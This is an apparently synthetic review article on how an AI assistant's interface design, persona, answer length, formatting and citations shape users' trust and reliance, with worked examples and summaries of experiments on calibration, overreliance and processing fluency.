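# Interface design, persona and misplaced trust in AI assistants

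## What it means for trust to match accuracy

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Each makes mistakes, and how often depends on the subject and the question.

People who ask an assistant about a rash or a tax rule mostly cannot judge the content of the answer, since they would not have asked if they knew. But they can notice an elegant page, a long and neatly formatted answer, or a friendly tone. Such a feature is a *cue* when people infer competence or good intent from it. An assistant's *persona* is the consistent character it presents through its name, voice, tone and way of speaking. Companies can change nearly all of this without changing the model's accuracy,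 so trust can rise even when the answers have not improved.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting the assistant's answer. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be trusted, regardless of how much people trust it.

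Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but other factors also affect whether they do. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may still prefer manual control because she is confident in her own skill. It is also common for people to rely on systems they don't trust much. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that many programmers distrust the accuracy of their AI tools and use them anyway. They object to studies that treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust, some of which have authors at companies with a commercial interest in adoption. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a model to save time or to find out what it can do, and that the relationship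 between trust and reliance is not linear.

The attitude itself has parts. The most widely used account is from management research, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, traced trust in another person to three judgments:

- *Ability*: the person has the skills for the task. This judgment is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with the analysis and keep him away from the client.
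- *Integrity*: the person keeps to principles one finds acceptable.
- *Benevolence*: the person wants to do one good, apart from any profit in it.

Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A very able manager with a spotless record may feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company's politics might do damage by repeating a confidence to the wrong colleague. Doubt about a manager's ability, integrity or goodwill can undermine trust, although some trust may survive a weakness in one of them.

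Philosophers dispute whether a program can have integrity or benevolence, and some think that talk of trusting AI is a mistake. Users still attribute these qualities to AI, and questionnaires can record that without settling the dispute. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 270 American Reddit users judge an assistant built into a Reddit page. Participants who saw the assistant as more personlike also rated it as more benevolent, after the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed, but did not reliably rate it higher on ability or integrity. These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, so they cannot show that seeing an assistant as personlike causes users to believe it means well. A single overall trust score would hide the difference between these ratings. A user who thinks an assistant is on her side and a user who thinks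 it knows medicine could give the same total, though only the second has formed a view about whether its answer is right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See were concerned with accidents and other failures in which people trusted automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See proposed three measures to describe how far trust departs from what a system can do.

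*Calibration* is the match between trust and the system's real capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If someone trusts a system that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, a person might let an assistant translate a letter unsupervised and still check every citation it produces. With high temporal specificity, trust changes when capability changes, for instance when a company changes the model behind the same chat window.

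In the factory-control experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators were fairly good at judging each part of a system separately. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This seems harder to do with an AI assistant, because it presents translations, arithmetic and legal citations in the same window and the same voice.

Trust can also be at the right level for bad reasons. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between *well-grounded* trust, which matches the system's real trustworthiness, and *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. A manager misled by forged performance reports has trust that is justified but not well-grounded. If a user trusts an accurate assistant because the page looks professional, her trust is well-grounded without being justified, and it will stay the same even if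 the next version is less accurate.

A trust rating therefore can't be judged good or bad on its own. A rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale is an improvement if users had been underrating a good assistant and a deterioration if they had been overrating a poor one. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." People who are inclined to trust automation are also not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures under one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. An honest system may also lose trust that it didn't deserve. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that open disclosure of error rates and data practices would make chatbots more trustworthy and might make users trust them less. Their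 position paper presents no new data, but the reasoning holds for any user who was too confident to begin with.

### Counting the wrong answers people accept

To judge whether users rely on an assistant appropriately, a researcher has to know which of its answers were right. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, and *underreliance* is the share of right answers that a user rejects. *Discrimination* is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A user who accepts every answer, or accepts answers at random, has a discrimination of zero.

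An invented example shows why all of these numbers are necessary. Suppose a company offers the same assistant behind a plain interface and a polished one. Users accept 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones with the plain interface, but 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones with the polished interface. Users who reject an answer find the right one by other means half the time.

| | Plain interface | Polished interface |
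|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 45% | 75% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 15% | 5% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 20 points |
| Final accuracy if the assistant is right 80% of the time | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Final accuracy if the assistant is right 50% of the time | 60% | 55% |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 answers, assistant right 80% of the time | 90 | 150 |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 answers, assistant right 50% of the time | 225 | 375 |

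The accuracy figures add up the ways a user can end with a right answer. With the plain interface, users end with a right answer 92.5% of the time when the assistant is right (85% accepted, plus half of the 15% rejected) and 27.5% of the time when it is wrong (half of the 55% rejected). If *p* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, final accuracy is 0.925*p* + 0.275(1 − *p*). For the polished interface, it is 0.975*p* + 0.125(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.75. Above that, the polished interface produces slightly better results because users reject fewer right answers, but below it the results are worse because users accept too many wrong ones.

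So a study that measured only final accuracy could find that polish helps or hurts, depending on which model it used. In both cases, users of the polished interface accept two-thirds more errors and distinguish right answers from wrong ones half as well. The break-even point also depends on the user. If someone would find the right answer 80% of the time after rejecting the assistant's, polish helps them only when the assistant is right more than about 92% of the time. For someone who would find it 20% of the time, the threshold is about 43%. Measuring only accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is a poor assumption if some questions are about drug doses.

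Experiments measure reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance, 8 measured underreliance and 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since a user may give high ratings to a system that merely agrees with her.

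They also describe a disagreement over what counts as reliance. Suppose a user believes the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the assistant also names Sydney. The traditional measure counts this as overreliance because she ends up with the assistant's wrong answer. A newer approach excludes the case because the assistant didn't change her answer. It counts only cases where the two disagreed, and measures how often the user moved from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one and how often she kept a right answer against wrong advice. The newer measures reveal more about the assistant's influence, but they require a record of what the user thought beforehand. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one. Everyday chatbot use rarely provides one, since people tend to ask before they have settled on an answer.

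Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition on other grounds. Experiments often find that a person with an AI does better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers break down the mistakes, the largest group often consists of wrong recommendations that the person accepted, which suggests the opposite. The invented example has exactly this shape. With the plain interface and an assistant that is right 80% of the time, users score 79.5%, so they would have done better to accept everything. But of their 205 errors per thousand, 90 are wrong answers accepted and only 60 are right answers thrown away. (The remaining 55 are wrong answers that users rejected and then failed to replace with right ones.)

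Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two faults. They start from the *reliance level*, the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her own judgment, and compare her with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. *Reliance loss* is what she loses by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by following it on the wrong occasions, at that same overall level. Telling people how accurate the system is might fix reliance loss, while discrimination loss calls for better information about individual answers, or more motivation to use it. On this view, a person who accepts a rare error from an almost perfect system was unlucky rather than overreliant. That seems right as a judgment of the person's rationality, but the simple rates better describe how many errors get through, and they are easier to collect.

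Both approaches depend on someone being able to judge whether the answers are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output may be partly correct, or may concern a life choice for which no benchmark exists. Nobody has a satisfactory way to measure the rate of overreliance on that kind of advice.

### Why people read polish as evidence

A user who trusts a well-written answer more than a clumsy one is following a rule that used to work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how well. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

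odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (how common the cue is in accurate sources ÷ how common it is in inaccurate ones)

Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of texts on some subject are accurate, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that polished prose is four times as likely in accurate texts as in inaccurate ones. Seeing that a text is polished should then raise the reader's odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. This large increase in confidence is reasonable, even though it is based on the prose alone.

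If polish took no effort, it might appear in 98% of accurate texts and 95% of inaccurate ones. The ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.03, so seeing polish should raise a reader's belief that a text is accurate only from 60% to about 61%. A reader who kept using the old ratio would still arrive at 86% and be 25 points too confident. Clumsy writing would remain a useful warning, lowering belief to about 38%, but only about 3 texts in 100 would be clumsy. If effortless writing also increased the share of inaccurate texts in circulation, the starting figure of 60% would be too high as well.

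Economists explain the old ratio by *costly signalling*, a theory that Michael Spence developed in 1973 for the job market. A signal is informative when it takes good candidates less effort to send than bad ones. Tailoring an application, for example, is worthwhile only for those who can do it well and have a real chance of the job. Able and less able candidates then behave differently, so an employer can tell them apart, at least roughly, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If the signal becomes effortless for everyone, the result is a pooling equilibrium, in which all candidates send the same signal and the employer learns nothing from it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to prose in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Articulate text used to take education and editing, and they call it a "Fluency Trap" when readers go on trusting such text as if it still did. In their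 experiment, participants with no aid showed no detectable ability to tell true summaries from fabricated ones.

The psychological side of the habit is *processing fluency*, the feeling of ease in taking something in. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* separates perceptual fluency, which is ease in recognising something, from conceptual fluency, which is ease in working out its meaning. Clear type gives perceptual fluency, and a well-organised explanation presumably gives conceptual fluency. People often treat the ease as a sign of truth. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed participants true and false statements either in black on white or in hard-to-read yellow on white. Participants judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often, whether or not they were true. *Make It Short and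 Easy* presents evidence that ease also affects judgments of people, with simple usernames making sellers and other strangers seem more trustworthy, beyond the effect of their recorded reputation.

Fluency does not always make a statement seem truer. The first experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* added pictures that carried no evidence but presumably made statements easier to process. The pictures had no effect on judged truth, which depended entirely on whether the statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. This is encouraging for a reader comparing sources, but it offers little help to someone with one assistant, whose right and wrong answers come from the same source in much the same style. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that language models can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as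 facts, and that users come to mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how employers responded when a written signal stopped being informative. They studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, since it predicted who would complete the job. Once language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting this, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In a simulation of the earlier market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

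In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site before and after it launched its own AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Experienced employers changed their behaviour more than newcomers did. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch, so Galdin and Silbert's simulation may overstate the damage when buyers have another signal to use.

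People can therefore unlearn a cue fairly quickly. An employer on Freelancer.com sees whether the finished website works and can check a reputation score before the next job. But someone who asks an assistant about a rash may never find out whether the answer was right, and users without such feedback tend not to calibrate their trust.

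## How the visual design of an interface affects trust

Users see an assistant's layout, colours and logo, and perhaps a menu of things it can do, before they read any of its answers. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), an analysis of the pages of several commercial assistants, describes Claude's page as clean and minimal and Microsoft Copilot's as relying on the surrounding brand for credibility. Grok's page reminded users to verify its outputs only in a line of small text under the input box. The analysis interprets such choices as ways of projecting authority. Experiments can test whether these choices increase users' trust, and the earliest ones used cash machines.

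### The aesthetic-usability effect

*Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (Grishin and Gillan, 2019) describes a 1995 study in which Kurosu and Kashimura asked 252 people in Japan to rate 26 screen layouts for a cash machine. People tended to expect the layouts they found more beautiful to be easier to use, with a correlation of 0.59. Their expectations were much more weakly related to the features meant to make the layouts easy to use.

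Those people only looked at the screens. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested whether the impression would last after people used the machine. They had 132 engineering students in Israel rate nine layouts, all with the same elements in different arrangements. Each student then carried out 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash or checking a balance, on a simulated machine. Its layout was the one they had rated most beautiful, the one they had rated least beautiful, or one in between. For half of the students, the researchers deliberately made the machine harder to use. It paused for an extra nine seconds per task on average, some buttons failed on the first press, and one task had no shortcut. Tasks took 37.5 seconds on the faulty machine and 23.5 seconds on the good one.

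Afterwards, students who had used the most beautiful layouts rated the system easier to use, while the faults made no statistically significant difference to the ratings. Researchers call this the *aesthetic-usability effect*. The correlation between beauty and ease of use was 0.66 before the tasks and 0.71 after them. Ratings of how much information the screen contained had little to do with its beauty, which suggests that students were not simply giving every quality the same mark.

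Tractinsky and colleagues offered three possible explanations, which their experiment could not distinguish between. People may assume that a product with one well-designed feature is well designed throughout. A first impression of beauty may influence later judgments, which psychologists call a halo effect. Or an attractive screen may put people in a better mood, which leads them to rate everything more favourably.

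The result is limited because each student used only one machine, so those with the slow one couldn't compare it with a faster one. Students in the beautiful condition also expected their machine to be easier. Before using it, they rated its layout about 7.3 out of 10 for ease of use, compared with 3.6 in the ugly condition. The researchers still found an effect of beauty after adjusting statistically for those expectations, but each final rating was the answer to a single question after one short session.

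### Failed replications and longer use

In *Is beautiful really usable?* (2012), Tuch, Roth and colleagues built four versions of one online shop, combining an attractive or unattractive look with good or poor usability. Eighty people rated the shop after seeing a screenshot for ten seconds, and again after using it to find particular items. Its looks did not affect how usable they thought it was at either point. But people who had struggled with a poorly usable version found it less attractive afterwards, apparently out of frustration.

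The results may conflict because very poor usability outweighs the effect of good looks. Tuch and colleagues describe their usability manipulation as strong. But the faults in the cash machine were also substantial, lengthening each task by 60%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Two later experiments followed people for longer and found no effect either. Grishin and Gillan had participants complete three tasks on a simulated website for patients, on four occasions. Usability ratings rose with practice and depended on how usable the site really was, but not on its looks. In *Visual aesthetics and user experience*, Sauer and Sonderegger (2022) had 110 people operate an expensive coffee machine once a week for seven weeks. Half used a machine covered in an unattractive pattern. Independently, half had a washed-out display with numbers in place of labels such as "Espresso". Participants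 rated the patterned machine as less attractive and the badly labelled one as less usable, but the pattern did not affect perceived usability, even in the first week.

Sauer and Sonderegger also review studies in which the effect appeared and then faded. In one, looks influenced people's expectations of a product but no longer mattered after they had tried it. In another, the advantage of an attractive mobile phone wore off over two weeks. A third found that an unappealing website's looks counted against it less as people used it repeatedly within a single session. All three fit the idea that people use looks as a substitute for information they don't have yet. A few minutes with a coffee machine, for example, are enough to find out whether its labels make sense.

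Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Aesthetics and Performance*, combined 25 studies with 3,025 participants to answer a related question: whether people perform better with attractive interfaces. On average they did, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random user of the attractive version would outperform a random user of the plain one about 53% of the time. For websites alone, the estimate was 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied so much between studies that, taken at face value, they imply attractive design worsens performance in about a quarter of settings.

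These figures measure how quickly and correctly people worked, not the size of the effect on perceived usability, let alone on trust. But they make it hard to argue that designers should avoid attractive interfaces on the grounds that attractiveness harms users' work, at least when the content is sound.

### Visual appeal and the credibility of websites

Research on websites addresses trust more directly. Grishin and Gillan cite Karvonen and colleagues (2000) and Robins and Holmes (2008) as evidence that a site's looks influence its credibility. *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI* (Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Yashmi and colleagues in which visual appeal contributed more to trust in a website than ease of use did. Thielsch and colleagues report that people evaluate the look of an interface in just over half a second, which is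 too short to check any claim on it.

But a shopper may trust a site with her card number without having a view on whether its product descriptions are true. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) tested belief in content more directly. About 600 people read texts laid out as ChatGPT answers, Wikipedia pages or plain text. Their ratings of the texts' competence, trustworthiness and clarity did not differ substantially between layouts. If a respected design added much credibility, the Wikipedia version should have scored higher than the plain one. However, participants rated the texts as highly credible in every layout, which left little room for a better design to raise the scores.

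Presenting false information as a conversation can make it more credible, even when the format makes no difference on average. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared true and false health texts presented as a conversation with a language model, an online article and a discussion forum. Overall, people found the texts equally credible in the conversation and the article, but they found the false texts more credible in the conversation. They still rated true texts above false ones in every format, so the conversation seems to have only narrowed the gap. People also found false texts more credible in the forum than in the article, which suggests that the back-and-forth of a conversation was responsible and not anything specific to AI. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search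 with ChatGPT* supports this reading. Its participants, who watched someone else's searches, found information more credible from a conversational agent than from static text, partly because they had a stronger sense that someone was there.

### A university's name on a commercial model

Many organisations now rent a language model from a technology company and offer it through their own web page, so researchers can compare two interfaces to nearly the same system. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that had launched such a chatbot in late 2024. The 116 who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT answered the same questions about each, on scales from 1 to 5. *Hallucinations* are plausible but false statements by a model.

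| | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Same pattern among people who used only one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | No, the gap disappeared |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | Yes |
| Perceived usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | Yes (no reliable gap) |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | Yes (no reliable gap) |

Both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users of the university's chatbot could switch to other models, and 41% of the 116 had done so, but the results were the same among the 68 who said they never had.

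Hannig and colleagues also checked whether the university's chatbot really made fewer errors. They asked both systems 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. A second test measured how well each system recognised hallucinated answers. The university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%. Neither test explains why users noticed clearly fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot.

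It would be tempting to conclude that the university's logo made people trust the same model more. But a good deal else differed:

- The university set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its wording is, to zero.
- Its chatbot had no web search, file upload or voice input.
- It warned about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT had a permanent line under the text box.
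- The university processed data within the EU and kept conversations out of model training.
- People used its chatbot almost entirely for work or study, and used ChatGPT more often and for private purposes too.
- Everyone rated the university's chatbot first.

ChatGPT had also been public for over two years, so some users may have been remembering the mistakes of older models.

One result counts against the logo in particular as an explanation for the gap in trust between the chatbot and ChatGPT. If the logo had led people to trust the chatbot because they trusted the university, the gap should have been widest among those who trusted the university most. Those people did trust the chatbot more, but they also trusted ChatGPT more, by a similar amount. The researchers had planned for about 250 users of both systems and got fewer than half that many, so they could have missed a modest difference.

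Some of the extra trust may have been deserved. The trust questions covered good intentions as well as ability, and a public university with stricter data rules could reasonably score higher on intentions. The lower number of reported hallucinations is harder to justify. People may have read the university's answers less suspiciously or had fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

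### Functions, dashboards and descriptions

A company can also advertise what its assistant does by listing more functions on the page. In the Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues, the assistant appeared in a panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. One group saw only a summary of the post. The other saw topic tags, a summary and a fact-check, under a header that gave the number of functions. The second group considered the assistant more multifunctional. They rated its intelligence only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The groups did not differ reliably in how they rated its ability, integrity or benevolence.

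The longer panel contained more text and more functions, which, if anything, should have made the assistant look more capable. The researchers aimed to detect medium-sized effects, so they may have missed a small gain in trust. Participants also judged prepared outputs and had little chance to test the assistant themselves.

Adding functions to the page had little effect in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Across all participants, however, thinking the assistant was multifunctional was strongly associated with thinking it was intelligent. A survey without the experiment would have been misleading, because a designer who saw only that correlation might conclude that adding functions makes an assistant seem smarter.

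A statement about where the model comes from seems to have a stronger effect. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students feedback on their own practice job interviews. Half read that the feedback came from an advanced model made by Meta, and half that it came from a basic one built by a graduate student. Human raters had actually produced all of it by the same method. Students who thought it came from the advanced model agreed with the feedback more, moved their own ratings further towards it and were more willing to apply it. Yet they did not report significantly more trust in the system, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in what they did with the advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the company's name from that of the technical description, and neither is part of the visual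 design.

Layout can also put a chatbot at a disadvantage. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard, a screen that displays the underlying data directly. Participants valued the chatbot's efficiency and often used its answers to finish the task despite doubting them. Their confidence ratings were no higher for the chatbot, and when asked which system they would choose based on confidence, their preference shifted towards the dashboard. They wanted to inspect the data themselves, which is a better reason to prefer a layout than how attractive it looks.

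### From usability to accuracy

Most research on attractive interfaces is about usability, so it is risky to apply it to trust in an assistant's answers. People notice a slow button immediately, but often get no sign that an answer is false. If appearance matters most when people have no direct evidence, it could affect trust in accuracy for much longer than it affects perceived usability. This is plausible, but extrapolated from studies of phones and websites.

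There is also reason to expect a weaker effect, because halo effects are selective, as Tractinsky and colleagues point out. According to the research they cite, people strongly expect attractive strangers to be socially competent, less strongly expect them to be intellectually competent, and do not expect them to have more integrity. It's not surprising that people confuse beauty with ease of use, since both are qualities of the screen, but the truth of a sentence about a drug dose is much less closely related to how the screen looks.

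Very few experiments vary only the look of a modern assistant. Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi came close by giving students ChatGPT's answers through three interfaces that differed in font and avatar, though they recruited only nine people and analysed seven. Five of the seven named the interface with a mechanical logo and a robotic font as the least trustworthy or among the least. But when asked directly whether each tool was trustworthy, the seven gave it an average of 3.9 out of 5, as high as either alternative. It scored lower on whether its interface inspired confidence, so they may have disliked the design without trusting the answers less. Several also complained about the content of the answers, which differed between interfaces.

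*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* had a far larger sample, but its participants read and rated finished texts. Neither experiment shows whether a better-looking page leads people to accept more wrong answers. Testing that would require showing people the same mixture of right and wrong answers in two designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50% in the share of wrong answers accepted, researchers would need nearly 1,600 independent judgments of wrong answers for each design.

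## Length, formatting and citations in the answer

ChatGPT's answers often look like short reports. According to *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), an average response contained two or three headings, seven bullet points, two numbered points and eleven passages in bold, but only 0.6 links to outside sources.

A company or a user can change most of an answer's presentation without changing its facts. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics. Adding an instruction to write flowing prose without formatting removed the headings, bullets and bold text from eleven models' essays and left only a trace in the twelfth's. Length is just as easy to adjust, and a program can attach references after the model has finished writing. Experimenters can therefore vary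 the presentation and keep the conclusion the same, although a longer explanation always adds some content.

### Longer explanations

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers with access to those probabilities can estimate how confident the model is, but users normally see only the text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short-answer question, they show the model its own answer and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

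*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

The *calibration gap* is how much further users' confidence strays from the true accuracy than the model's own confidence does. To measure each side of it, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the errors:

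calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

Suppose a user gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 12 of them are. She gives another 20 answers a 60% chance, and 11 are right. Her errors are 30 points and 5 points, which average 17.5.

The *discrimination gap* is how much worse users are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

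| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If a reader only accepts or rejects answers, her AUC (counting ties as half) is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates at which she accepts right and wrong answers. A score of 0.59 therefore corresponds to a difference of 18 percentage points, and 0.75 to a difference of 50. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the reader.

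Users' calibration was also worse than the models', mainly because users were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how users ranked the answers. But the even sampling probably made the models' scores look better than they would on a typical set of questions.

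A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave no reasons, only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not.

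Yet participants judged the answers no better with long explanations. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference. They had little knowledge to check the reasons against. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

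People who couldn't evaluate the reasons in the long versions still gained confidence from them. Because the long versions contained more reasons as well as more words, the experiments can't show whether padding alone would have the same effect.

### Explanations and reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used an AI assistant's answers. They asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. Participants had help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave either a bare answer or an answer with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both.

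| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Participants' final accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when Theta gave bare answers, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. Many participants therefore probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta gave it. The acceptance rates use the traditional measure of reliance, which also counts agreement that Theta did not cause.

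Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants likewise followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

An explanation can still be useful evidence if it contains something the reader can check. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. A longer answer gives an attentive reader more chances to catch a mistake like this.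 For a reader who can't check any of it, the length mostly reflects the instructions given to the model. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, got their short explanations by asking for as few words as possible.

Length can also distort experiments on other cues. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether an assistant is more persuasive when it refers to the user's personal circumstances. Answers with these references were about 20 words longer, and the effect of the personal references alone was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for length. Because length and personal references changed together, the analysis can't show which of them persuaded people.

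### References and trust

Several experiments have tested whether people trust an answer more because it has references, even when the references are useless. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a website ten questions of their own. The website passed each question to ChatGPT, cut the response to at most three sentences and displayed it with no citation, one or five. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Adding one citation reliably raised trust, with no reliable further increase from the other four.

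The website chose these citations by sending each finished answer to Google and attaching the top results. A false answer could get five links as easily as a true one, because a search returns pages about the same subject whether or not they agree with the text. So even the citations that the researchers called valid were weak evidence that an answer was true.

Some participants saw random citations, which the website took from other people's questions. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by about 0.13, which was 0.27 less. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. The evidence for this is weaker than the researchers suggest, because a difference of 0.13 between groups of about 870 and 1,064 ratings could easily be chance. There is better evidence that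 random citations raised trust less than valid ones, which indicates that relevance mattered to some extent.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each participant rated nine answers on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One group saw clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. The effect on trust was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though it was larger among people without a college degree.

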